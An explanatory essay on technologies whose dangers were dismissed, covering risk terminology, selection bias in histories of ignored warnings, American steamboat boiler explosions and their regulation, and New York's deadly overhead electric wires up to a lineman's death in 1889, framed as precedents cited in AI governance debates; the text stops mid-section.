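# Technologies Whose Dangers Were Dismissed: Electricity, the Electric Chair and Other Precedents Used in Arguments about AI

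## What it means to dismiss a danger

New technologies have often hurt people in ways that somebody had foreseen. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described how asbestos dust harmed the people who breathed it. The British government decided to ban white asbestos a century later, in 1998. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) opens its collection of fourteen case studies with this delay. Historians and risk analysts study such cases to find out why societies act late and what helps them to act in time. People who argue over the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) use the same history, often to support the claim that every major technology causes accidents and becomes safe because engineers and lawmakers learn from them what to correct.

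Testing that claim requires establishing who knew what, when they knew it, and what they could have done about it. A few terms are needed to do this.

### Basic terms

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a pan of hot oil on a stove. Exposure is contact between people and a hazard, measured by number of people, time or dose. For example, a child might play beside the stove for an hour. Risk combines the chance of a harm with its severity, given the exposure. The child has a small chance of a severe burn beside the stove and almost none if she plays in the garden, though the oil is equally hot in both cases.

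Professions define risk and exposure differently. Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018) concluded that a single agreed set of terms was not realistic, and their *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* lists seven acceptable definitions of risk alone. In epidemiology, according to HealthKnowledge's public-health textbook *Risk and hazard*, risk is the probability of harm, regardless of its size. The British product-safety regulator, OPSS, includes both probability and size. In PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, exposure covers people and buildings in hazard-prone places, whereas a doctor usually means contact with a harmful agent. These distinctions matter for old statistics, because a low death count may mean that a technology was not very dangerous or only that few people had yet been exposed to it.

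Aven and colleagues give several ways to put a number on risk. One of them is an expected loss:

expected loss = P(hazard occurs) × P(exposure, given the hazard) × expected damage, given both

Suppose that a heater has a one in a hundred chance of leaking carbon monoxide during a winter, that someone is at home for half of the leaks, and that a leak with people at home poisons two of them on average. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.5 × 2, or 0.01 poisonings per heater per winter, so a city with 10,000 such heaters should expect about 100 poisonings each winter. A better heater lowers the chance of a leak, a rule against heaters in bedrooms lowers the chance that someone is exposed, and an alarm that wakes sleepers lowers the number poisoned. Aven and colleagues caution that expected losses are informative for large populations and for one person's risk, but not otherwise. If a single event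 would strike the whole city at once and nobody has measured its probability, the same multiplication gives a figure with little evidence to support it.

Latency, the time between exposure and visible harm, lasts hours for sunburn but can last most of a working life for other harms. When the delay is that long, asking whether anyone has been harmed yet is a poor test of safety. *Latency Period Among Asbestosis Cases in South Korea* (Kang and colleagues, 2025) found a mean of 45 to 46 years between first exposure and diagnosis in 1,110 people with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The study's registry covers people officially recognised as victims by 2021, so the average leaves out anyone who has yet to fall ill. South Korea completed its ban on asbestos in 2009. At the average latency, a worker who first breathed the dust in 2008 would be diagnosed in about 2053.

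An early warning is a credible, dated statement of a danger, made before people generally accept that the harm is real. For example, a tenant might write to her landlord in March that the stairwell smells of gas. To dismiss a credible warning is to fail to act on it adequately. The landlord might deny the smell, promise to send a plumber after the summer, or decide that a small leak costs less than new pipes. All three are dismissals, although only the denial involves an error about the facts.

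Denial often rests on treating an absence of evidence as proof of safety. British vets identified "mad cow disease", a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986, and for years afterwards the government reassured the public by citing the lack of evidence of danger. By the European Environment Agency's account, research on whether cows passed the disease to their calves, which they did, began only in 1989, and experiments on whether cattle could catch a related disease of sheep began only in 1996. Organisations can also delay without claiming that there is no danger. Jeff Da Costa, a researcher at the University of Reading who writes on floods, argues that organisations that wait for certainty, whether for procedural, financial or reputational reasons, are likely to warn people too late.

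A false alarm is a warning that led to action or fear and that later evidence showed to be wrong, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke detector and everyone leaves the house. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on public warnings, defines it more simply as an event that does not occur when a warning is issued. That definition works for storms, which forecasts cannot affect, but it works badly for technologies, because people who heed a warning may prevent the event. If a tenant writes to warn of a dangerous pipe, and the landlord replaces it and nobody dies, the letter was not a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, therefore set a stricter test for what they call a regulatory false positive. Authorities must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must show, with at least "high confidence", that the activity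 did not pose it. Their test leaves out scares that never led to regulation, though these still cause needless fear and reduce attention to the next warning.

People can get a warning wrong by dismissing a real danger or by acting on a false alarm. The precautionary principle is a rule for choosing which error to risk, and it holds that serious possible harm can justify action before the proof is complete. Aven and colleagues record a strong version, on which people should take precautions or refrain from the activity, and a weaker one, on which regulators may act without conclusive evidence. The European Environment Agency gives the example of John Snow, the London doctor who recommended removing the handle from a street pump during a cholera epidemic in 1854. Five years earlier, he had published evidence linking cholera to polluted water, but it fell well short of proof. Removing the handle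 risked making some Londoners walk further for water, while leaving it on risked more deaths. Few choices about technology are as lopsided, because the suspected technology usually has benefits that people would miss.

### Four situations that look alike

People who say a society "ignored the dangers" of a technology may mean any of four situations, which call for different remedies.

In the first case, nobody knew of the danger, as when a family paints a nursery with a new paint whose toxicity no chemist has tested. The European Environment Agency calls this "societal ignorance" and distinguishes it from risk and uncertainty. Under risk, in this narrower sense, people can list the possible outcomes and attach probabilities to them, as with dice. Under uncertainty, they have the list but no sound basis for the probabilities. Under ignorance, the list itself is incomplete. Research, monitoring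 and keeping alternatives open all help with ignorance. The plea that nobody knew still deserves some suspicion. The agency's editors argue that several synthetic chemicals showed warning signs from the start: they were new, they dispersed readily, and there was enough evidence that they persisted in the environment. Even without knowing what problem might appear, anyone could have inferred that it would take many years to undo.

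In other cases, some people knew of the danger but could not get a hearing. The agency uses the term "institutional ignorance" for information that exists somewhere in society but does not reach the people who decide. This can happen without anyone suppressing the information. The people who introduced MTBE, a petrol additive used in place of lead, relied on specialists in engines and air pollution. They largely disregarded available information about how long it persisted in water and how it made the water taste. More laboratory research would have done little to help them, because what they lacked was advice from a water chemist.

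People may also know about a danger and accept it for the benefit, as every household with sharp knives does. OPSS notes that how tolerable a risk seems usually depends on the benefits that come with it and on how well somebody appears to control it. But people who accept a risk for themselves may also impose one on others, as a driver does to pedestrians when he speeds through a village. In his preface to the 2001 volume, the agency's director, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, wrote that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and easy to assign, whereas the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, later and more widely spread. An official can therefore accept a danger on behalf of people who have never heard of it. Further evidence seldom settles such a case, because the disagreement is about values and who should bear the costs.

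Finally, an interested party may know of a danger and exaggerate it. A locksmith who tells every customer that burglars are working the street profits from their fear. His motive is a reason to check his figures, but it is not evidence that the street is safe. Commercial interest can also lead people to play down a danger. Hansen and Tickner describe companies and think tanks that deliberately manufactured doubt about real hazards and complained of over-regulation. In both cases, the remedy is for someone who gains nothing from the answer to measure the danger.

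A case can move from one of these situations to another over time, or fit two at once. For example, a firm may exaggerate the danger of a rival's product while the authorities still underestimate it.

### Three dates

Dates help to tell the situations apart. For its 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency asked contributors when the first credible scientific warning of potential harm appeared in their case studies, and what regulators and others then did or failed to do. Adding the first recorded injury gives three dates to look for in each case: the first credible warning, the first documented harm and the first effective control.

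| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1900 | Workshops begin to use a new cleaning solvent |
| 1908 | A factory doctor publishes evidence that the vapour damages the nerves of animals (first credible warning) |
| 1915 | A hospital describes the first sick workers (first documented harm) |
| 1935 | Inspectors begin to enforce a law that requires sealed tanks (first effective control) |

From 1908 to 1915, a manufacturer could truthfully answer the doctor that no worker had fallen ill. The authorities then tolerated injuries already on record for another twenty years. Suppose each year of use injures 20 workers and the illness takes 15 years to show. By 1935 the solvent has injured 700 people, but only 400 have fallen ill. The other 300 fall ill by 1950, when most people believe the matter closed. Of the 700 injuries, 540 come from exposure after the doctor's warning. Sealing the tanks in 1915, when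 the news came from the hospital, would have spared 400 people, and sealing them in 1910 would have spared 500.

The calculated delay depends on the dates chosen, and each date involves a judgement. Whether a warning was credible depends on the standard of proof, and the agency's editors list several, from "scientifically based suspicion" to "beyond reasonable doubt". A historian who picks the lowest standard will find a longer delay and a worse failure. Hindsight also affects the choice, because once a danger has proved real, somebody can usually find an old letter that predicted it. The editors wanted their authors to judge by "the spirit of the times", yet most of those authors had taken part in the events. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it. Participants know the record better than anyone, but they may also find the early warnings clearer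 than people could have at the time.

The date of effective control needs equal care, because a law or a device may only move the harm. Taller smokestacks reduced sulphur pollution near the chimneys but did not reduce total emissions or their transport over long distances. Effective control should be dated from when exposure, or the harm from each exposure, actually fell.

### The selection problem

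Even accurately dated cases can mislead if people choose them for how they ended. A warning can turn out in four ways, and people remember only two of them well.

| | People acted | People did not act |
|---|---|---|
| The warning was right | Little harm follows, and few remember why | A disaster, which enters the lists of ignored warnings |
| The warning was wrong | A needless cost, which enters the lists of panics | Nothing happens, and the warning is forgotten |

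A history of disasters that followed ignored warnings can't show what share of all warnings deserve belief. Suppose 40 of 100 warnings are right, and people heed 30 of those and ignore the other 10, with terrible results. A historian who collects those 10 cases will find that the warnings were right every time. If only 10 of the 100 warnings had been right and people had ignored all 10, the historian would have found the same thing.

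Some published collections include only one kind of case. The editors of the European Environment Agency's first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) said openly that all its cases were "false negatives", hazards that governments had wrongly regarded as harmless. They had invited industry representatives to supply examples of the opposite error but found none suitable. The introduction to the second volume (2013) acknowledges the gap. *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, from the American advocacy group ACSH, has the reverse bias, since its title excludes any scare that proved sound. It begins with a scare over cranberries in 1959 and places the peak at one over Alar, a chemical used on apples, in 1989. A writer in Scientific American paired the needless fear of tractors with the well-founded fear of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that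 caused birth defects, but two examples show only that both kinds of fear exist, not how common each is.

One way around the problem is to start from a list drawn up before the outcomes were clear, as Allan Mazur of Syracuse University did. J. W. Anderson describes Mazur's work in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in *Resources*. Mazur took 31 public controversies of 1948 to 1971 from an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, and judged them a generation later, finding 18 warnings valid and 13 mistaken. This is much better evidence than a list of disasters or of panics, but Lawless gathered alarms that had become public issues, so the sample leaves out warnings that never got a hearing and those that a factory quietly heeded.

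Hansen and Tickner started instead with 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, and accepted only four as false alarms. Their count shows how often that accusation passed their test, but it cannot be used to estimate how often warnings in general are right, because the 88 cases were not a sample of all warnings. Cox (2007) disputed the classification itself, objecting in *Regulatory False Positives* that the study behind the count labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real".

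The claim that accidents make technologies safe also has a selection problem. The technologies people now call major are mostly the ones that stayed in use, and people are less likely to think of a technology that society gave up because accidents had not made it safe. There is also no accident to cite when engineers removed a danger before anyone was hurt.

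## Steam boilers, 1800 to 1915

James Watt refused to build high-pressure steam engines because he expected their boilers to explode. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built them, and boilers exploded on steamboats and in factories for more than a century. The United States did not seriously regulate the boilers of passenger steamboats until 1852, or most boilers on land until much later. People who believe that accidents make technologies safe can fairly cite boilers, since deaths eventually fell. Economists have also estimated how far people travelled by steamboat, and these estimates can help investigate why deaths fell.

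### Why boilers burst

A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. Under pressure, water stays liquid well above 100°C. If the shell tears, the pressure drops at once and part of the water flashes into steam, expanding to about 1,600 times its volume. Roughly 3% of the water would flash at 10 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure, and about 16% at 150 psi. *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008), a history of a steamboat safety device, equates a cubic foot of boiling water at 60 to 70 psi with a pound of gunpowder.

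The steam also pulls at the shell. For a cylinder:

stress in the plate = pressure × radius ÷ thickness

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes a typical boiler on the Mississippi and its tributaries as 42 inches across, with walls of quarter-inch wrought iron. At 10 psi, its plate would carry a stress of 10 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 840 psi, and at 150 psi it would carry 12,600 psi. Rivet holes, rust and bad iron left less sound metal to bear the load. Bernhardt describes boilers with plate so thin that their sides could be seen to "pant" as the engine's valves opened and closed.

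Heat weakens iron further. In a steamboat boiler, hot gas from the fire passed through tubes called flues, which the surrounding water kept cool. The water typically stood only one inch above the flues, compared with about fourteen in a locomotive. If it fell below them, the flues could grow red hot and collapse. Scale, the mineral crust that boiling water leaves on metal, could overheat a plate even in a full boiler by keeping the water off the iron. Most steamboat explosions happened at or near docks. Langlois and colleagues attribute this to the pump that fed the boiler, which ran off the engine's main shaft and so stopped when the boat stopped, while the fire kept burning.

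The simplest safety valve is a plug held down by a weight. Steam lifts the plug and escapes before the pressure becomes dangerous. Steamboat crews could defeat the valve by adding weight, which gave them more power to keep off the rocks in a swift current or to race. Passengers bored by a long trip often urged the captain to race. Bernhardt cites an 1830 report of a captain who jumped onto the safety valve during a race and swore that he would beat the other boat or blow up.

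### Watt's warning

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studied boilers for lessons about software, writes in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021) that Watt's engines ran at only 5 to 15 psi. Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England designed engines in which high-pressure steam pushed the piston directly. These were lighter and more powerful for their size. In September 1803, a high-pressure boiler exploded at Greenwich. The historian Richard Hills, quoted in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005), writes that the boy who knew how to work the engine had gone to catch eels and a labourer stopped the engine without releasing the safety valve.

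Trevithick complained that Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, were spreading exaggerated reports of the explosion. He may have been right, since they sold the rival engine, but the danger was real. Factors other than pressure also mattered. Langlois and colleagues note that low-pressure boilers, mostly on eastern boats, had injured more people than high-pressure ones in the early American record.

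Watt's campaign slowed the spread of the new engine in England and pushed its makers to add safety devices, such as lead plugs that were supposed to melt when a boiler overheated. Explosions continued, partly because engineers understood the engine much better than the boiler. After a deadly explosion in London in 1815, which the engineer Marten described in an 1866 paper, Parliament appointed a committee to study the subject. In 1817 the committee recommended frequent inspections, but the government did not introduce them.

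### Theories and experiments

In the United States, high-pressure engines let steamboats carry people and goods up the fast western rivers, but they also led to boiler explosions. The Commissioner of Patents counted 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 that killed 2,562 people. Later historians' estimates of the deaths range from 2,221 to 3,270.

Engineers disagreed about why boilers exploded. Some thought that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen inside a hot boiler and that the gas then exploded. Others thought that cold water pumped onto red-hot iron turned to steam all at once, or suspected electricity. These explanations were sincere, but they also tended to excuse the boiler's builders, since thicker plate would do little to protect against exploding gas.

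In February 1830, the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, reports that steamboat owners refused to help his investigators and told them the matter was none of the government's business. Ingham then read that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanic arts, was studying the same problem, and he agreed to pay for its experiments. Alexander Dallas Bache, the scientist in charge, expected them to cost about $1,500. Historians generally consider Ingham's funding the first federal grant for scientific research.

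Bache's group built a small glass boiler, so that they could watch the water while they measured its temperature, and a larger iron one. They also blew up boilers in an abandoned quarry. They found that:

- water did not break down into explosive gas inside a boiler;
- adding water to a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, and more water lowered it further;
- a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as violently as a sudden one;
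- steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy in safety plugs, so that they no longer melted when they should.

Bache solved the last problem by enclosing the alloy in a metal tube, which let heat through but shielded the alloy from the pressure. A second group, under Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure how strong iron and copper remained at high temperatures. The Institute reported in 1836 and 1837, and called for inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties.

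The experiments had ruled out the most mysterious explanations, but few of the people who ran boilers heard about them. The report on explosions appeared in the Institute's own journal and in a separate printing of only 500 copies. Langlois and colleagues think that popular understanding changed around 1849, when the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one. In the previous section's terms, the operators' lack of information was institutional ignorance, although some engineers did not want the information. In December 1850, the *Knoxville* exploded at New Orleans. Thomas Haldeman, the captain of a nearby boat, wrote that a boy had offered the *Knoxville*'s engineer a pamphlet on explosions that same day, and that the engineer had refused it, saying he understood his business.

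### Careless engineers and reluctant owners

The public mostly blamed engineers like him. An engineer on the western rivers might have apprenticed for only three months, and Haldeman claimed that hardly one in twenty could do the calculation for a safety valve. The Franklin Institute also concluded that negligence and incompetence caused many explosions. There was a lot of truth in this, but it conveniently left out the owners, who chose these engineers and could have paid for better training. Leveson adds that critics rarely blamed the designers, who had assumed that careful and capable people would run their machines.

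The owners and their allies opposed regulation by appealing to property rights and to the enormous benefits of steam power, which was opening up the West. William Redfield, a steamboat agent, argued that regulation would make owners feel less responsible for safety. This is a serious objection, since an owner with an inspector's certificate may stop looking for defects himself. Senator Thomas Hart Benton's argument was weaker. He said that almost all masters and owners were men of the highest integrity, and that he had never met with an accident in all his travels because he always asked whether the machinery was in good order. His experience is weak evidence that asking kept passengers safe, because those who asked and were killed could not report it.

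Some states passed their own laws, beginning with Alabama's inspections in 1826. These did little good, because a boat on the lower Mississippi could pass through ten states.

### The laws of 1838 and 1852

On 25 April 1838, the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues report 151 deaths, while *Invention & Technology*'s figures imply more than 180. The Senate had already passed a steamboat bill, and the House now agreed to one.

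The Act of 1838 required an inspection of each boiler every six months but gave inspectors no standard to apply. An inspector's only income from the work was the $5 the owner paid for each visit, so a strict inspector risked losing customers. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and it exposed crew members to manslaughter charges if their negligence caused a death. Few victims sued, in part because many owners had no money to pay damages.

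The Act of 1852 created a federal Steamboat Inspection Service, so owners no longer paid the inspectors. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and pump it to one and a half times its working pressure. This is a much safer way to find a weak boiler than running it, because cold water stores little energy and a bad seam leaks instead of exploding. The law also required licences for engineers and pilots, enough feed water, iron plate stamped by quality, and a safety valve in a locked case. It capped the working pressure, at 110 psi according to Langlois and colleagues and 150 according to Bernhardt. Western owners supported some of these changes, including the licences. In return, they got rid of the rule that an explosion was evidence of negligence.

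Bernhardt found that crews often ignored the pressure limit and that inspectors were satisfied if they could keep boats to 170 psi. The Treasury also pushed hundreds of boats to fit a "safety guard" that used Bache's enclosed alloy. The guard apparently worked badly, engineers called it "humbug", and it had disappeared by the early 1860s.

Even so, explosions fell sharply. Langlois and colleagues give yearly figures, which can be added into eight-year totals. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile.

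| Period | Person-miles (billions) | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1829–36 | 2.1 | 49 | 448 | 24 | 220 |
| 1837–44 | 6.0 | 74 | 777 | 12 | 130 |
| 1845–52 | 12.0 | 103 | 1,191 | 8.6 | 99 |
| 1853–60 | 20.8 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

A contemporary recalled in Scientific American that disasters had been "constantly on the increase" before the 1852 law. Their number had risen, but travel had grown even faster, so the risk of an explosion on a given journey had fallen by almost two-thirds. It fell by another three-quarters in the eight years after 1852.

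These figures complicate the standard history, John G. Burke's "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966). Langlois and colleagues summarise Burke as arguing that the unregulated system had failed, and that public outcry and scientists' efforts gradually weakened the belief that owners' self-interest would protect passengers. They reply that boats were becoming safer per mile from the beginning. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 law, but a large one from the 1852 law.

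If explosions had continued at the 1845–52 rate, there would have been about 178 in the next eight years. Their projection of the earlier trend, without the law, gives about 131. The actual number was 47. So roughly a third of the improvement came from the existing trend, and roughly two-thirds from whatever changed around 1852.

The law probably accounts for a large part of that change, but not all of it. Glass water gauges, wrought-iron boiler ends and the "doctor pump", which kept feeding the boiler while the boat was docked, all spread in the years just before the law. The projected rate is more than four times the actual rate in 1853 but less than twice the actual rate in 1860, which suggests that the law may have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway. Bernhardt reports that Denault, who compiled the data, found no proof in his 1993 thesis that the inspection service had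 lowered the rate of deaths and injuries, and that he gave more credit to government research on the strength of boilers.

### Boilers on land

The 1852 law did not cover factories or locomotives. In 1869, Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* complained that there was almost no state supervision of boilers on land, although there were hundreds of them for every one on water.

Insurers filled part of the gap. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after the explosion of the steamboat *Sultana*. It insured and inspected boilers, and according to the engineering magazine Design World, its inspectors set high standards for construction. This avoided the main fault of the 1838 law, because an insurer that approves a bad boiler has to pay when it bursts. Insurers later took a similar interest in electric wiring. *Steam*, a boiler maker's book, reports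 that Hartford had inspected 799,582 boilers and found 522,873 defects by January 1888. But insurance was optional, and owners with the worst boilers had good reason to avoid an inspector. In 1897, the company still counted 365 explosions in the United States.

Leveson writes that boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain in 1905 and 383 in the United States, which had only about twice the population. She attributes the difference to the high standards that Britain had enforced since the later nineteenth century. Peter Bartrip argues in *State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that British lawmakers turned to regulation partly because the common law had failed to cope with technological change. American steamboat victims had faced a similar problem when they tried to sue owners who had no money.

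Also in 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed dozens of people. The state adopted boiler rules in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers produced a model code for other states in 1914–15. Design rules can deal with dangers that an ordinary inspection misses. For example, cracks can grow for decades in a lap seam, where one edge of the plate overlaps the other. According to Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old machinery, only X-rays or cutting into the seam can reliably find them. The Society's code therefore bars lap-seam boilers more than 20 years old from high-pressure service, whether or not anyone has found a crack.

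Credit is harder to divide on land, because the explosion counts do not show how many boilers were in use. The gap between Britain and the United States in 1905 suggests that better steel was not enough, since manufacturers in both countries could buy it. Design probably mattered too. Water-tube boilers, which hold their water in many small tubes, store about as much energy for their weight as some older types, but a single failure is less likely to release it all at once. *Steam* makes this argument on behalf of a company that sold such boilers, but the physics is sound.

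Replacement cannot explain the improvement on the western rivers before 1860, because people were travelling further by steamboat in each period. It matters more for the twentieth century, when factories changed to electric motors and fewer people worked beside a boiler. Deaths would have fallen even if the remaining boilers had been no safer.

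## Electric wires over New York, 1878 to 1890

In 1884, the New York legislature ordered electric companies in the state's largest cities to move their overhead wires under the streets by November 1885. Almost four years after that deadline, a lineman named John Feeks burned to death in the wires above a Manhattan street corner while a lunchtime crowd watched. By then the city already had a law and a board of officials to deal with the danger, but they had achieved very little. The city therefore knew that electric wires were dangerous before Feeks died, although popular accounts often treat his death as the accident that revealed the danger.

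### Why street lights needed thousands of volts

Voltage is the pressure that pushes electric charge through a wire. Current, measured in amperes, is the rate at which the charge flows, and resistance, measured in ohms, is how strongly a material opposes the flow:

current = voltage ÷ resistance

The power a line delivers is its voltage times its current, so a company can supply the same power with a large current at low voltage or a small current at high voltage. High voltage is cheaper because wires lose power as heat in proportion to the square of the current. At ten times the voltage, the same wire carries a tenth of the current and wastes a hundredth as much power. The company can also save money by using thinner copper.

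The first electric street lights were arc lamps, which made light by driving a current across a gap between two carbon rods. Companies connected them in series, one after another on a single loop of wire, so the generator had to supply enough voltage for all of them. Thomas Edison, in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (1889), explained that each lamp needed about 50 volts and a circuit usually had 40 lamps, for a total of 2,000 volts. Splitting the lamps into four circuits of ten would have reduced the voltage to 500 per circuit but, by his estimate, required two and a half times as much copper.

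Edison began working on indoor lighting in 1878. His lamps were much dimmer than arc lamps, and he connected them in parallel, like rungs between the two rails of a ladder. Each lamp received the full 110 volts, and an extra lamp added to the current without raising the voltage. Low voltage required heavy copper wires and a power station within about a mile of every customer.

Edison's system used direct current (DC), which flows one way. Alternating current (AC) reverses direction many times a second, so a transformer, a pair of wire coils around an iron core, can raise or lower its voltage. From 1886, George Westinghouse sold a system that sent AC through the streets at high voltage and lowered the voltage before the current reached customers' lamps.

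According to Edison, nearly all arc-light generators had a commutator, a rotating switch that keeps the current flowing in one direction. It had too few segments to keep the current steady, so the voltage rose and fell without reversing. This "pulsating" current, as people called it at the time, was a rough form of high-voltage DC, and it also killed people. Many later accounts nevertheless describe New York's arc lights as another AC system.

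### How a lighting wire killed people

The insulation on the overhead lines was poor when new and got worse with age. Edison blamed air, moisture, rubbing and the vibration of the current. One electrician compared the insulation to a rag soaked in molasses.

A single bare spot might do no harm. A lighting circuit is a closed loop, and if no part of it touches the earth, someone who touches it at one point doesn't complete a circuit. But if the wire has also worn through half a mile away and is resting on a wet iron post, the earth is connected to the loop, and current can flow through a person standing on the pavement who touches the wire. If 20 arc lamps lie between the two points, at about 50 volts per lamp, there are about 1,000 volts across the victim.

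A lighting wire could injure or kill someone who never touched it. Telegraph and telephone wires ran on the same poles, and a sagging one could rub against a lighting wire until their bare metal touched. The sagging wire then carried the lighting voltage, perhaps for several blocks, to people who had good reason to think it harmless. In November 1889, the Ann Arbor Register's *The Deadly Wires* reported that a fallen telephone wire on Fourth Avenue had touched a lighting circuit somewhere above. A horse stepped on the wire and burned to death. Its driver tried to help it, and the shock knocked him into the gutter. A police sergeant who was looking for the wire then walked into it.

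How much current passes through a body depends mostly on the skin. Dry skin may have a resistance of tens of thousands of ohms, but water lowers that resistance and high voltage breaks through the skin. The rest of the body offers very roughly 1,000 ohms between hand and foot, so 1,000 volts can drive about an ampere through it, far more than is needed to kill. About a hundredth of an ampere of AC can lock the muscles of a hand around the wire. About a tenth of an ampere through the chest, for a second or so, can make the muscle fibres of the heart contract out of step. In this condition, called ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers instead of pumping, and the brain soon runs out of oxygen. Larger currents can also stop the heart or breathing outright and burn the flesh. Doctors in the 1880s had no way to restore the rhythm of a fibrillating heart.

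AC is more dangerous than steady DC at the same low voltage, because it takes roughly three or four times as much DC to cause fibrillation. Edison cited experiments by the French scientist d'Arsonval, who found that AC above 120 volts killed animals, while a 420-volt battery killed them only when he repeatedly interrupted its current. The difference mattered much less to a lineman on an arc circuit, since 2,000 volts of either kind could easily kill him. Edison himself listed high-voltage DC as dangerous to life. But he understated the danger of his own system when he called anything up to 200 volts harmless, since 110 volts can push about a tenth of an ampere through a person with wet skin.

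### The burial law

Power lines were the third set of wires on American poles, after telegraph and telephone lines, according to *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (2023). The Brush Electric Light Company opened a central station for arc lights in New York in 1880, and by 1886 the streets had more than 1,500 of these lights, according to CUNY, the city's public university. Other companies strung their own lines beside Brush's. By the end of 1887, lines carrying up to 6,000 volts hung among telegraph, telephone, fire alarm and burglar alarm wires. About a third of the wires belonged to defunct companies, and nobody maintained them.

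The danger was avoidable, because Chicago and most European cities required companies to bury high-voltage lines, and Edison had put his low-voltage network under the streets of lower Manhattan in 1882. Court records show that New York also had such a rule but failed to carry it out, although some histories say it had none.

Judge Van Brunt set out the history of the laws on burying New York's wires in *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant* (1889). The Act of 1884 required companies to bury their wires but provided nowhere to put them, and people soon recognised that the companies could not comply. An Act of 1885 created a commission to plan underground conduits for cables, called "subways". In 1887, the commission hired a private company to build the conduits and rent them to the other companies. The legislature approved the contract and put a new Board of Electrical Control, which included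 the mayor, in charge of all the wires. Once a conduit was ready in a street, the board could give owners 90 days to move their wires into it. By the autumn of 1889, the two largest arc-lighting companies, Brush and United States Illuminating, still did not have enough conduits for their wires, and the board had not allowed them to build conduits to their own plans.

The rules also stopped the New York Electric Lines Company from burying its wires. The company asked the courts to make the city let it open the streets, but a court refused because the company lacked the subway commissioners' approval. The case, *People New York Electric Lines v. Squire*, reached the U.S. Supreme Court.

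Western Union, the telegraph company, resisted for a different reason, arguing that an 1866 federal law gave it the right to run lines along any post road, which legally included every street on a letter carrier's route. It obtained a court order that stopped the city from removing its poles. On 15 April 1889, in *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Mayor of the City of New York*, Judge Wallace of the Circuit Court lifted the order. He held that a state could tell a telegraph company where to put its wires for public safety, even at great expense to the company. He protected only the wires on the elevated railway, because he doubted that the city could remove them altogether.

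The city then began to cut down poles. By then, five years had passed since the first law.

### The deaths of 1888 and 1889

A blizzard in March 1888 brought down poles and wires across New York. In a letter to the *New York Post*, the electrical engineer Harold P. Brown named three people who died in the weeks after the storm. A boy called Streiffer died after touching a loose telegraph wire on East Broadway on 15 April. A man called Witte died outside 200 Bowery, and William Murray, a lineman for the Brush company, died at 616 Broadway on 11 May. Brown complained that after every accident the newspapers called for the wires to be buried, while the electricians responsible for the system kept quiet or blamed somebody else. The Edison archive dates the letter to June 1889, but Brown apparently wrote it a year earlier.

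Brush's arc machines produced pulsating DC, so the usual popular claim that AC caused all three deaths is doubtful. Brown, who later became the best-known opponent of AC, recalled in a December 1888 publication that deaths from the lighting companies' carelessness had led him to suggest ways to make arc lighting safe. But he argued that nothing could make safe the high-voltage AC that companies were using for incandescent lamps. His alarm in the spring therefore seems to have begun with arc lighting.

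The United States company insisted that its lines were perfectly safe. When the lighting companies told Mayor Hugh Grant the same in 1889, he replied that the city learned from the coroner about the people who touched their wires.

The wires became more dangerous while the companies and the board argued over repairs. Under the 1887 law, nobody could put up or maintain overhead wires without the board's permission. The companies blamed the board for the condition of their wires, saying it had refused reasonable requests to replace worn lines. They may have been partly right, since a board that wants overhead wires gone has little reason to approve new ones, but a company that expects to bury its wires soon also has little reason to spend money on them. The companies could have asked a court to order the board to issue permits, but Van Brunt found that they had not made "the slightest effort"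 to do so. By their own account, the board had agreed in August 1889, before the worst run of deaths, to let them replace old wires.

Brown's letter to Edison of 22 October 1889 lists six people who died in New York in about five weeks. They included linemen at both of the main arc-lighting companies, a superintendent at another lighting company, and a fruit dealer called Giuseppe Mazza. On 9 October, the day after the fifth death, the board told all companies to stop using their overhead lighting wires until the board's expert certified them as safe. The next day, in the New York Sun's *Mayor Grant Right*, the mayor argued that no insulation could make electric wires safe, and Edison agreed.

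### The death of John Feeks

On 11 October, Feeks, who worked for Western Union, climbed a pole at the corner of Chambers and Centre Streets to work on what he took to be low-voltage telegraph wires. One of them had touched a lighting line some distance away. He grabbed it with his bare right hand, and the current apparently left through the steel climbing spike on his left boot. It killed him almost at once, but his body stayed caught in the wires for most of an hour, burning and giving off sparks. Thousands of people gathered below. Many aldermen saw it because the pole stood close to the city's government offices.

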